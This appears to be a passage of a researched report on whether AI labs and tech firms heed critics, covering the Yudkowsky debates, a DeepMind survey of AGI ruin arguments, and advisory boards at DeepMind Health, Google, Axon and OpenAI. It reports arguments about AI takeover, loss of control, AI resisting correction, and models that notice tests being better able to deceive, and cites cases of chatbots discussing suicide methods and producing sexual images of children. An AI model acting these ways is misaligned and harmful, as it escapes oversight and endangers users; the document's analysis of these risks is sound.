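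Shah pointed out that Yudkowsky had earlier listed the same idea among the more plausible "miracles" that might save humanity. Shah suggested a milder objection, that any AI able to make a real difference to alignment research would almost certainly be dangerous already. Ngo clarified that his claim covered any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, not only narrow ones. Individual humans are generally intelligent but can't destroy the world, so he saw no reason why every general AI should be able to.

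Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that consequentialist planning was a major danger. But he expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually, leaving a period when systems were useful but not yet lethal. Simple precautions might lengthen that period. For example, if an AI only writes plans and people carry them out, a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to foresee the result. Shah thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper jump. He called how gradual the change would be "a major crux" and wished the earlier debate had spent more time on it.

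Yudkowsky answered that optimists are vague about what their helpful AI would do. He said they imagine it giving people complete recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. This is a good objection to a proposal that never describes one system that is both powerful and safe, but it doesn't show that no such system can exist.

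Nobody conceded the main point, but Shah revised his summary before publishing it in his newsletter. The exchange therefore changed the published argument, the second of the four levels of effect. Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and his view seems much the same as in 2021. He told Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AI will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, but that there are enough suggestive arguments to justify a lot of work on preventing it.

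Later events have supported one of Ngo's predictions, that fairly narrow AI would become superhuman at many kinds of science. In 2026, as Mills reported, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and as far as anyone knows that model could not overpower humanity. The proof doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, which was about alignment research in particular. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, but it is much harder for people to check a plan for controlling an AI cleverer than they are.

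### A bet with the update written down

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how quickly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected a "soft takeoff", in which people steadily scale up existing technology over decades and its effects grow fairly predictably. Yudkowsky expected a "hard takeoff", in which AI takes the world by surprise and quickly becomes able to save or destroy it. They struggled to find a near-term event on which their forecasts differed, but eventually settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, about the same as the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

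In early 2022 Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that if an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Because he thought gold so unlikely, to be consistent he could lower his hard takeoff probability only to about 28% if no AI won.

He also worked out what the result should mean to an observer who had trusted the two men equally. The odds in Yudkowsky's favour would be multiplied by

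$$\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2 \ \text{ after a gold medal, or } \ \frac{0.84}{0.92} \approx 0.91 \ \text{ without one.}$$

The observer would end up giving Yudkowsky either 67% or 48% of their trust. A reader objected that this swing was far too large for a question that neither man had studied carefully. Christiano agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. The change is tiny, but it is an unusually clear case of a critic causing a change, because Christiano said why he made it.

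AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won the bet. Christiano doesn't seem to have said whether he then moved to 50%. One reader said they had by then lost track of the disagreement behind the bet. Epoch AI, a research group, argued that the medal provided little new information, because earlier models had already solved problems of similar difficulty. But those earlier models would still have surprised someone who had made a forecast in 2022.

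In September 2026 Christiano wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk that a rapid acceleration in AI would cause an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. That sounds closer to Yudkowsky's view in 2021 than to Christiano's own at the time. But Christiano attributed his concern to the pace of recent progress and the continuing difficulty of alignment, and he had given a hard takeoff a 30% chance long before.

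### DeepMind's survey of 2022

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. DeepMind's alignment team discussed the list, and eight members anonymously rated how much they agreed with each argument. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, published that August, reports their ratings and lists the nine arguments with the most agreement, the four with the most disagreement and 16 that divided the team.

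| Yudkowsky's argument | The team's ratings | A respondent's comment |
|---|---|---|
| An unaligned superintelligence could easily take over | Among the most agreement | It depends how carefully people monitor the system |
| Accepting human correction doesn't come naturally to a consequentialist AI | Among the most agreement | Developers can avoid building AI that is so consequentialist |
| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | Divided | Western labs could cooperate, which might buy enough time |
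| A very weak AI isn't enough to prevent disaster | Divided | Narrow AI could help people cooperate |
| No output that people can check is powerful enough to save the world | Divided | Checking an answer is easier than producing it |
| Someone must carry out a pivotal act | Among the most disagreement | Better regulation or stronger restrictions would be a better use of AI |
| A world that is going to survive would probably have a plan by now | Among the most disagreement | Many worlds that survive may have no plan |

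The team therefore accepted much of Yudkowsky's account of why alignment is hard, but rejected parts of his view of what the world would have to do about it. They split over whether weak AI could help, the question that Ngo and Yudkowsky had argued about. They also agreed with Yudkowsky less than their scores suggest, because people often accepted an argument as stated but gave it less weight than he did. The scale recorded this as something like "mostly agree", and the organisers later wished they had asked for two separate scores.

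These ratings can't show whether Yudkowsky had changed the eight respondents' minds, because nobody recorded their views before they read the list. They had also discussed the arguments together before rating them, so their opinions weren't independent. One respondent said they could have written the arguments they agreed with, and often had. If that was typical, much of the agreement predated the list. Yudkowsky may still deserve some credit, since he had been writing about these dangers for 20 years and may have influenced people before they joined a lab.

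The organiser did not rerun the survey, but guessed in a later comment that the results still held or that the team's opinion had shifted somewhat towards disagreement. By then the team was working on nearly everything the survey had listed as a possible implication for its research. Some of that work, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), was already under way in 2022, so the overlap isn't good evidence that the list changed the team's plans.

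The organiser also thought that models' ability to deceive lagged a little behind their usefulness for alignment, which would favour Ngo's side. That was a judgement about much weaker models. About three years later, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that models' awareness of being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that notices a test is better able to deceive, though it isn't necessarily doing so.

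### What moved the people who spoke up

Yudkowsky and Soares took their case to general readers in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A year later some lab staff gave a similar warning, though with much lower probabilities. When Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. Yudkowsky had long made the same complaint, but DeepMind's respondents had mostly denied that the world needed the kind of plan he had in mind.

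Zeteo, a news site, named nine researchers who raised the alarm within 72 hours, six of whom still worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Julie Steele, of OpenAI's safety team, said in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down.

None of the three Anthropic researchers credited the book or any outside critic in the statements that Axios quoted. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he decided to leave because of the pressure to win combined with models that were becoming harder to monitor. He thought the year's cyber incidents had made the danger evident. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected a company under pressure to race to start skipping steps. Leaving after four months, two months before any of his shares vested, meant giving up money, although he still held equity in OpenAI.

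Coxon also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at the lab justify pushing ahead. If he is right, outsiders might do more good by questioning what lab staff believe about their rivals than by repeating that AI is dangerous, which many of them already think.

Anthropic, too, cited its own research when it endorsed the July statement on slowing AI development. In a passage quoted by thezvi, it pointed to work on AI self-improvement that it had published the month before. This account of where its concern came from is convenient, because a company looks better if it finds a danger itself than if critics have to point it out. It is also plausible, since the labs see new models first.

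The burst of warnings may reflect greater candour more than a change in belief. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Some had already been fairly open in public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Axios the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

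People who doubt the risk of extinction have no more visible converts at the labs than other critics do. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, worries about cyberattacks and disinformation but said he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the September warnings as a "doom loop". None of the lab staff in these exchanges credited a sceptic with lowering their estimate of the risk. Shah, a lab researcher, is fairly sceptical that catastrophe will happen by default, but he already held much the same view in 2021.

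### Do labs ignore their critics?

Safety researchers at the labs have answered a hostile critic in detail that few other companies' staff have matched, so the complaint that labs ignore their critics is unfair to them. Shah went through Yudkowsky's case sentence by sentence, and eight of his colleagues answered a list of 43 arguments and published their objections.

Some critics accept this but want the chief executives to defend themselves in a debate, because they make the decisions and stand to become extremely rich. Defenders of the labs answer that technical staff are better judges of technical arguments, and that executives have every reason to be careful, since an AI catastrophe would kill them too. The second argument is weak because people who stand to gain a fortune soon are good at persuading themselves that a distant danger is small, even to themselves. The critics are also right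 that a researcher's reply doesn't commit the employer to anything. The DeepMind survey, for example, opened with a disclaimer that it did not represent the company's views.

Christiano, who took part in the 2021 debates, has a new job that lets him influence decisions more directly. He is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and sits on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. The foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, though he used to work at OpenAI. The committee can halt the release of a model, but it is less clear whether it could stop OpenAI from using an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which is where Christiano thinks control could be lost.

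## Advisory boards at DeepMind Health, Google and Axon, 2016 to 2022

The OpenAI committee that Christiano joined can halt a release. Most outside boards can only advise, including the well-being council that OpenAI appointed in 2025. Three earlier boards, at DeepMind Health, Google and the police supplier Axon, also had no power over decisions. They dealt with patient privacy, face recognition and armed drones, so they are evidence of how technology companies treat their advisers, but provide little evidence of what AI labs believe about catastrophe.

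### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, launched a health unit in February 2016. Its first product, Streams, was a phone app that alerted hospital staff to patients at risk of sudden kidney damage. The app used no AI. The Royal Free, a London hospital group, had given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test it. New Scientist criticised the arrangement that April, and other media followed.

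Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, appointed nine independent reviewers to scrutinise DeepMind Health. He chose them himself but had not worked with any of them, and wrote that the company needed people "to yell at us". They included Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, whom the others elected as chair. DeepMind (2017) stressed that it had invited them long before any criticism from regulators or the media. However, the Science Media Centre dates the invitations to June 2016, two months after the New Scientist article. If that is right, the panel may have been a response to critics.

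The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described its unusually generous terms in its first annual report. Members signed no non-disclosure agreements, could speak to the press whenever they wished, and could hire any expert without the company's approval. Their only duty was to publish a report each year. DeepMind gave them a budget of £50,000 and agreed to raise it when they spent £59,315.

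The panel spent much of this money on specialists. Security auditors found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, none of them serious. A lawyer concluded that DeepMind had only processed the patients' data on the Royal Free's behalf, which made the hospital responsible for any breach of data protection law. The panel accepted this and declined to comment further on the most controversial question it faced. The day before the panel published its report, the Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law.

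Campaigners thought the panel had been too soft. medConfidential, a group that defends medical privacy, said DeepMind itself was still breaching privacy law. The reviewers had called for a new way to test software without exposing patients' records. The campaigners replied that such methods already existed and that DeepMind had not used them.

### What the company changed

In its reply, *Independent Reviewers* (2017), DeepMind Health accepted most of the panel's recommendations. It promised to publish all its future contracts with the National Health Service (NHS), though it had already published three. At the panel's suggestion, it had also met many of the medical royal colleges, the doctors' professional bodies. But the panel had asked it to consider whether managers or lawyers might use the app's records against hospital staff. The company answered that other hospital software already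 recorded the time of each action, and promised little beyond following industry guidelines.

The panel's clearest influence was on the app. The panel's ergonomics consultants had recommended improving a button that asked clinicians "Will you see this person", adding a warning for when a phone lost its signal, and providing better ways to sort patients. A year later, according to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), the company had replaced the button's yes-or-no answer with three options, developed the warning and changed some of the filters. These changes count as decisions, the highest of the four levels of effect. The panel probably deserves the credit because the changes matched its specific requests, although hospital staff who tested the app may have asked for some of them too.

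It is harder to say who caused the larger changes. DeepMind and the Royal Free replaced their original contract in November 2016, after the press criticism and eight months before the panel's first report. The panel saw the greatest improvement in how DeepMind consulted patients and the public, an area the panel had criticised in 2017. But the regulator's ruling came out in the same week as that criticism, and DeepMind was responding to the ruling when it wrote "We got that wrong" and admitted that it had built tools for clinicians without being accountable enough to patients.

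### The warning about Google

In its second report, in June 2018, the panel asked how DeepMind Health planned to make money. The unit had made commitments that went further than the law required, and the panel asked what would happen to them if its managers left or if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, told it to break them. The panel urged the unit to make its separation from Alphabet harder to undo.

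In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) replied on DeepMind's behalf that the company was still developing its business model and would share its ideas later. King also pointed out that contracts already prevented DeepMind from using patient data except as hospitals instructed. That was reassuring about the data, but the panel had asked about promises that were not legally binding, and King proposed no way to protect them.

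The panel had meanwhile agreed to new terms. Members had asked to be paid because unpaid work limited how much time some of them could give, and DeepMind would now pay them £6,157 a year. Its head of applied AI would have the final say on new members. The reviewers would also give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, which was far from a veto.

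On 13 November 2018 DeepMind announced that it was transferring the unit to Google, and Research Professional News reported that the panel would close. DeepMind said a panel focused on Britain was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. The panel had worked mostly on NHS hospitals, but that was as much a reason to add foreign members as to close it. By April 2019 the Wall Street Journal had reported that members had questioned their access to information, the weight of their recommendations and DeepMind's independence from Google, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

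The reviewers had therefore correctly identified the danger five months before the transfer, but could do nothing about it. The privacy regulator, which was in a stronger position, said it expected the measures from its audits to stay in place whoever owned the app.

### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its own board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019. The council would consider hard cases under the company's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). According to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*, Google wanted to avoid another backlash like the one over Project Maven, its work for the Pentagon. The council was to meet four times that year. Its eight planned members included the privacy researcher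 Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Joanna Bryson.

The dispute was about two other members, Kay Coles James and Dyan Gibbens. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2019), Google employees called for her removal because of views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". More than 2,000 employees signed a petition, according to 9to5Google. Neowin's *Google kills off its AI ethics council just a week after formation* reported that Gibbens ran a drone company, which troubled employees who had opposed Google's military work.

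Acquisti withdrew from the council. Bryson defended staying and, as 9to5Google reported, claimed to "know worse" about another member. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google dissolved it, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment". Google said it would "find different ways of getting outside opinions" but did not specify them.

The council had no time to influence Google. The company's own staff changed its decision, and their success also shows how hard it is to choose outsiders who think differently. The Senate committee had criticised Team B for drawing its members from one part of the political spectrum. Google chose from a wider range, and thousands of people inside and outside the company rejected its choices.

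James might have been a useful member by the averaging argument, since the head of a conservative think tank would probably make different mistakes from most Google engineers. But that argument is about estimating a quantity, and the employees objected to giving a say over AI's harms to someone they considered hostile to some of the people it might harm. They would also probably have discounted advice from someone they distrusted. Still, if a company's staff can reject its advisers, the company will mostly hear from outsiders the staff already respect, which makes it harder for outsiders to correct a view that the staff share.

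### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras. By 2022, its AI ethics board had 12 members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, chaired it. The members could see products that Axon was only considering and could inform the public about them. Axon had promised to consult the board but had not promised to follow its advice.

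At first Axon often followed its ethics board's advice. In 2019 it announced that it would not put face recognition on its body cameras, and The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) credits the board's work for the decision. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the resigning members added that Axon had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media and had supported laws to control licence-plate readers. Board members have an interest in believing that they mattered, but these members also admitted that Axon had rejected their advice at other times.

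The drone was a harder test because Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had been promoting the idea since at least 2019, when he described it in a book (Fortune, 2022). In 2021 Axon asked the board about a limited version, in which police would use a drone carrying a Taser where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board studied this for more than a year and worked out safeguards for a trial, including a ban on drones that could fire autonomously, but then voted against holding the trial. The Record reports that members thought the weapon would be too easy to abuse.

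On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Smith then decided to announce a much broader plan to install drones in schools and guide them with live surveillance cameras. The board had never evaluated this use. Friedman told The Markup, "I begged Rick not to go public".

| Date in 2022 | What the critics did | What Axon did |
|---|---|---|
| May | The board voted 8–4 against a trial | Kept the project |
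| 31 May to 2 June | Friedman called an emergency board meeting, and members pleaded with Axon to pull back | Announced the drones for schools |
| 2 to 3 June | The board publicly criticised the plan, and members of the public questioned Smith on Reddit | Defended the plan but admitted uncertainties |
| 5 June | A board member told Reuters that nine members were resigning | Paused the project later that day |

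Smith said he was pausing work "in light of feedback", according to a Reuters report republished by UAS Vision. He called the drone "an idea, not a product" in a statement quoted by Police Magazine, although Axon had said three days earlier that it had formally begun development. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that he also regretted that members had left before Axon "had a chance to address their technical questions". This complaint is weak for the original drone, which the board had discussed for a year. It is fairer for the school version, but Axon could have heard those questions by consulting the board before the announcement.

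### Advice or resignation?

The order of events suggests that advice alone would not have stopped the announcement or led to the pause. Smith went ahead despite a vote, a private plea and a public rebuke, then changed course within hours of the news that most of the board was leaving.

Axon faced public pressure that weekend in addition to the resignations. EFF, a digital rights group, had urged people to challenge Smith on Reddit, and afterwards thanked them as well as the board. A critic quoted by Gizmodo credited both the public outcry and the resignations. Their effects are hard to separate, because news of resignations adds to an outcry, and board members may find it easier to resign when the public is already angry.

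The earlier advice also made the resignations more damaging. Unlike ordinary critics of armed drones, the nine professors and campaigners who resigned could say that Axon had chosen them, that they had examined its proposal for a year, and that the company had then broken its promise to consult them.

Eight members had opposed the trial and nine resigned, so at least one person who had supported it also left. This suggests that the nine did not resign simply because they had lost an argument about drones. In their statement, they objected to the surveillance and to the way Axon had bypassed them, and said they had "lost faith" in the company as a responsible partner.

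Axon apparently did not change its opinion of armed drones when it changed its decision, and it continued to argue that they would save lives. When a shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that it abandon them, Axon replied that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it had analysed. It did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it.

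The pause did not end the project either. By January 2023 Axon was promoting armed drones again at its own conference, according to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones for the police and military. In September it told The Markup that it was still exploring the idea but had nothing for sale.

### The price of leaving

Board members can resign only once, and they lose their access when they do. The nine had valued what they called an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were planning, but after resigning they could no longer see what Axon did next. In January 2023 they used what they already knew to publish a report setting out their reasons for opposing the trial and the safeguards they had devised.

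Axon also chose their replacements. In September 2022 it introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by one of its executive vice-presidents, to advise on "a limited number of products per year". A year later The Markup found no reports from the new council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. Axon would not say directly whether the council was advising on the drone.

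Resignation therefore seems best suited to stopping a conspicuous decision when a company wants to benefit from its advisers' reputations. It would have been useless for most of what DeepMind's reviewers achieved, because details such as the wording of a button are too minor to resign over, and few people outside the hospitals would have noticed. A credible threat to resign might work better than resigning, because members who get their way keep their seats and their access. But they have to make the threat before the company commits itself publicly, and Axon's board had only a few days to do so.

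Some of Axon's former advisers concluded that companies should not choose their own critics. Max Isaacs, a lawyer who had worked with the board, told The Markup that relying on companies to set up such boards was "a very problematic concept". Ryan Calo, one of the nine who resigned, still thought ethical advice was worthwhile, but said "law needs to be a backstop".

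## OpenAI's well-being council and the plan for erotic chats

Like Axon, OpenAI chose its own advisers. On 14 October 2025 it announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise on how products such as ChatGPT affect users' mental health. Hours later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for adults. The council reportedly opposed the plan unanimously, and OpenAI shelved it in March 2026. By then staff and investors had also objected, and engineers had struggled to make the feature work.

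### Why OpenAI wanted advisers

In late August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that spring, sued OpenAI, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported. The family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. In September the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how chatbots from OpenAI and other companies could harm children and teenagers.

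OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it had begun convening the council "earlier this year". It published this a week after the lawsuit and before the inquiry. So although the council looks like a response to both, the inquiry can't have prompted the idea, and the lawsuit may not have either. But both gave OpenAI good reason to formalise and publicise the council.

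Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists the original members. David Bickham and Mathilde Cerioli study how media and AI affect children's development. The computer scientist Munmun De Choudhury and the psychologists Tracy Dennis-Tiwary and David Mohr work on technology and mental health. Robert Ross, a former paediatrician, used to run a large health foundation. Sara Johansen came from Stanford and Andrew Przybylski from Oxford.

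According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), members would advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI promised them regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but not a veto or public reports of their own like those DeepMind Health's reviewers wrote. The company wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make", accepting the blame for mistakes but also making clear that the advice isn't binding.

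### From announcement to postponement

Altman presented the erotica plan as a way to "treat adult users like adults". He said OpenAI had been cautious because of concerns about unhealthy attachments to AI, but could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) cites several people who said the announcement was unplanned and surprised the company's press team. Fortune (2025) reported that when critics including the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation objected, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world".

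The council had held its first formal session the week before. OpenAI described the session as a close look at the company's current work and a chance for members to meet the teams they would advise. The description doesn't mention erotica, so some members may have learned of the plan from Altman's post.

OpenAI planned to launch the feature, known as adult mode, in December. That month Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo and told teams to focus on improving ChatGPT's core, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*. OpenAI moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026.

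In January OpenAI briefed the council on the plan. The Wall Street Journal later reported that all the members opposed it. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, they argued that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would inevitably find a way in. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Members were "furious", according to Sherwood News's summary of the same report. According to both summaries, OpenAI had told the council that it was going ahead, so the council was objecting to a decision the company had apparently already made, much as Axon's board did after the Uvalde shooting.

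At least one senior employee had objected as well. TechRadar, which also relied on the Journal, reported that Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job soon after raising concerns about adult mode. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and followed an allegation of discrimination. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false".

In early March OpenAI delayed the launch again, this time without setting a new date. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, the company said it wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and proactive. It said it still believed in "treating adults like adults", but that "getting the experience right will take more time". The Journal's story about the council appeared later that month.

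On 26 March OpenAI confirmed a Financial Times report that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. The company said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to the news agency AFP in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

### What rests on the Journal alone

Much of this story comes only from the Journal. Many other outlets described the January dispute, but they were repeating the Journal's reporting, so they add no independent evidence. The Financial Times and Semafor did their own reporting, which supports some of the Journal's claims but not those about the council.

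| What the Journal reported | Support from other reporting |
|---|---|
| The council unanimously opposed adult mode in January | None |
| A member warned of a "sexy suicide coach" | None |
| OpenAI told the council it would go ahead anyway | None |
| The age check took about 12% of minors for adults | The Financial Times reported an error rate above 10% |
| Altman's announcement surprised staff | Semafor's sources said it surprised the press team |
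| OpenAI struggled to allow erotica while blocking illegal scenarios | Two people told the Financial Times much the same |
| Employees worried about the plan | The Financial Times reported objections from staff |

The first three claims are probably true. In the accounts of its reply to the Journal's story, OpenAI defended its age check without denying that the council had objected. But "unanimous" could describe a formal vote or a meeting in which nobody spoke up for the plan. The Decoder mentions a vote, while other summaries say only that everybody was opposed. The experiments on groupthink found that people in a meeting sometimes go along with a view they don't fully share.

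The two figures for the age check may also measure different things. The Journal's 12% is the share of minors the system misclassified as adults at one point in its development. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) interprets the Financial Times' figure as the system misjudging roughly one user in ten, which would include adults misclassified as minors. OpenAI told both newspapers that its system performed within the industry's normal range.

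Whether 12% is a bad result depends on what one divides by. The Journal put the number of minors using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week, so the system would have taken around 12 million of them for adults. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in all, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the other 800 million were adults and the system recognised every one of them, minors would make up

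$$\frac{12}{800 + 12} \approx 1.5\%$$

of the people it treated as adults. OpenAI could then say that over 98% of those with access to erotica were entitled to it, and the council could reply that millions were not. Both would be right. A stricter setting would keep out more minors but also lock out more adults, so the company had to decide how many wrongly excluded adults were worth one wrongly admitted child. The council's members knew more than most people about one side of that trade. Many of the 12 million would never have asked for erotica, however, so the figure is a ceiling on the number of minors exposed through this error, not a forecast.

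### Why OpenAI dropped the plan

The council's January warning came too late to cause the first delay. The "code red" memo is enough to explain that delay, since it was an instruction for everybody to work on something else.

The council may have contributed to the second delay, in early March. OpenAI publicly cited only other priorities and the need to get the experience right. According to The Decoder, the company also acknowledged that internal concerns and technical challenges had played a part. But OpenAI still intended to launch adult mode, so if the warning had any effect by then, it was on the timing.

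The indefinite postponement is the hardest step to explain because it has several good explanations. Engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual content and then had trouble getting them to produce it. When the training data included such content, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, which the engineers found hard to filter out. Some employees questioned how erotic chats served OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. One senior employee left over the issue and told the Financial Times, "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family; you should have human connections", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

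Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". According to The Next Web, this may have been the decisive objection. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had recently produced sexual images of real people, including children, and Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that this had spooked investors.

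In the same week, OpenAI also closed Sora, its video app, and described both Sora and the erotic chatbot as "side quests" from its work on tools such as coding assistants. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) presents the retreat mainly as a turn towards business customers amid growing competition from Anthropic. No report suggests that the council had campaigned against Sora, yet OpenAI dropped it, so OpenAI might well have dropped adult mode without the council's objection.

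The best evidence for the council's influence is the reason OpenAI gave in late March. The company said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" about the effects of erotic chats and users' attachment to AI, which is close to what the council had reportedly said about emotional dependence. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had talked about priorities. But the employee who left had also raised this concern, and Altman had mentioned unhealthy attachments in the original announcement. AFP and Engadget, in their accounts of the Financial Times report, name employees and investors as the people who pushed back and do not mention the council.

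The timing suggests that the warning may have mattered more once it was public. OpenAI kept its plan for adult mode for about two months after the council objected in private, then shelved it less than a month after the Journal published the objection. A company privately warned that its product might become a "suicide coach" can try to fix the product, but once newspapers have printed the phrase, the company also has to consider how a jury would react to it if a user later died. Still, the investors' doubts and the engineers' difficulties were becoming critical in the same weeks, and they would probably have been enough to stop a launch that spring. The council may have made OpenAI less likely to try again soon.

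The harm at issue also made OpenAI easier to influence than it might be on catastrophic risk. By March at least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI had listed them among the top risks to its business in a document for investors. The emotional dependence that advisers warned about already had named victims and was likely to cost OpenAI money, whereas nobody can bring a wrongful-death suit over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The advisers were also experts on children, technology and mental health, so their treatment is only weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to someone who thought its models might escape human control.

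OpenAI has not publicly revived the plan. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (September 2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. There has been no sign of a launch since.

### Parental controls and trusted contacts

The council seems to have had more say over how OpenAI built its safety features. The company consulted individual members about parental controls before it formally set up the council. OpenAI says they helped decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and that their feedback made the messages more caring and respectful. These were decisions, though small ones. The evidence comes from OpenAI itself, but it is specific about what the members changed. OpenAI doesn't credit them with the idea of parental controls, which it had begun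 building earlier in 2025.

The same is true of Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026. An adult user can nominate a friend or relative, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, trained staff review the case and can send the contact a short alert that doesn't include the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) credits the council, the American Psychological Association and a network of more than 260 physicians, so we can't tell who contributed what. OpenAI had also said in August 2025, before it announced the council, that it planned to connect users with trusted contacts.

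De Choudhury praised Trusted Contact in OpenAI's announcement, four months after the council's reported revolt over adult mode. So at least one member kept working with the company after it disregarded the council's advice, and nobody is known to have resigned in protest. If the members had followed the example of most of Axon's board and resigned in January, they might have stopped adult mode sooner, but they would not have helped design Trusted Contact.

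By June 2026, though, OpenAI's list of council members had shrunk to six and no longer included Johansen or Przybylski. Johansen had joined the company by August, when OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) gave her title as head of mental health and well-being product policy. It isn't clear why Przybylski is no longer listed. An adviser who takes a job at the company can influence far more decisions than one who attends occasional meetings. But the council loses an outsider, and the remaining members may find it harder to criticise policies that a former colleague now oversees.

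On 18 August OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. It has tighter limits on sexual content and is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). These rules address both of the council's reported worries about adult mode, at least for teenagers whom OpenAI correctly identifies. Elgan, a technology journalist, thought the launch proved that OpenAI knew how to make its chatbot less harmful and chose not to do so for adults.

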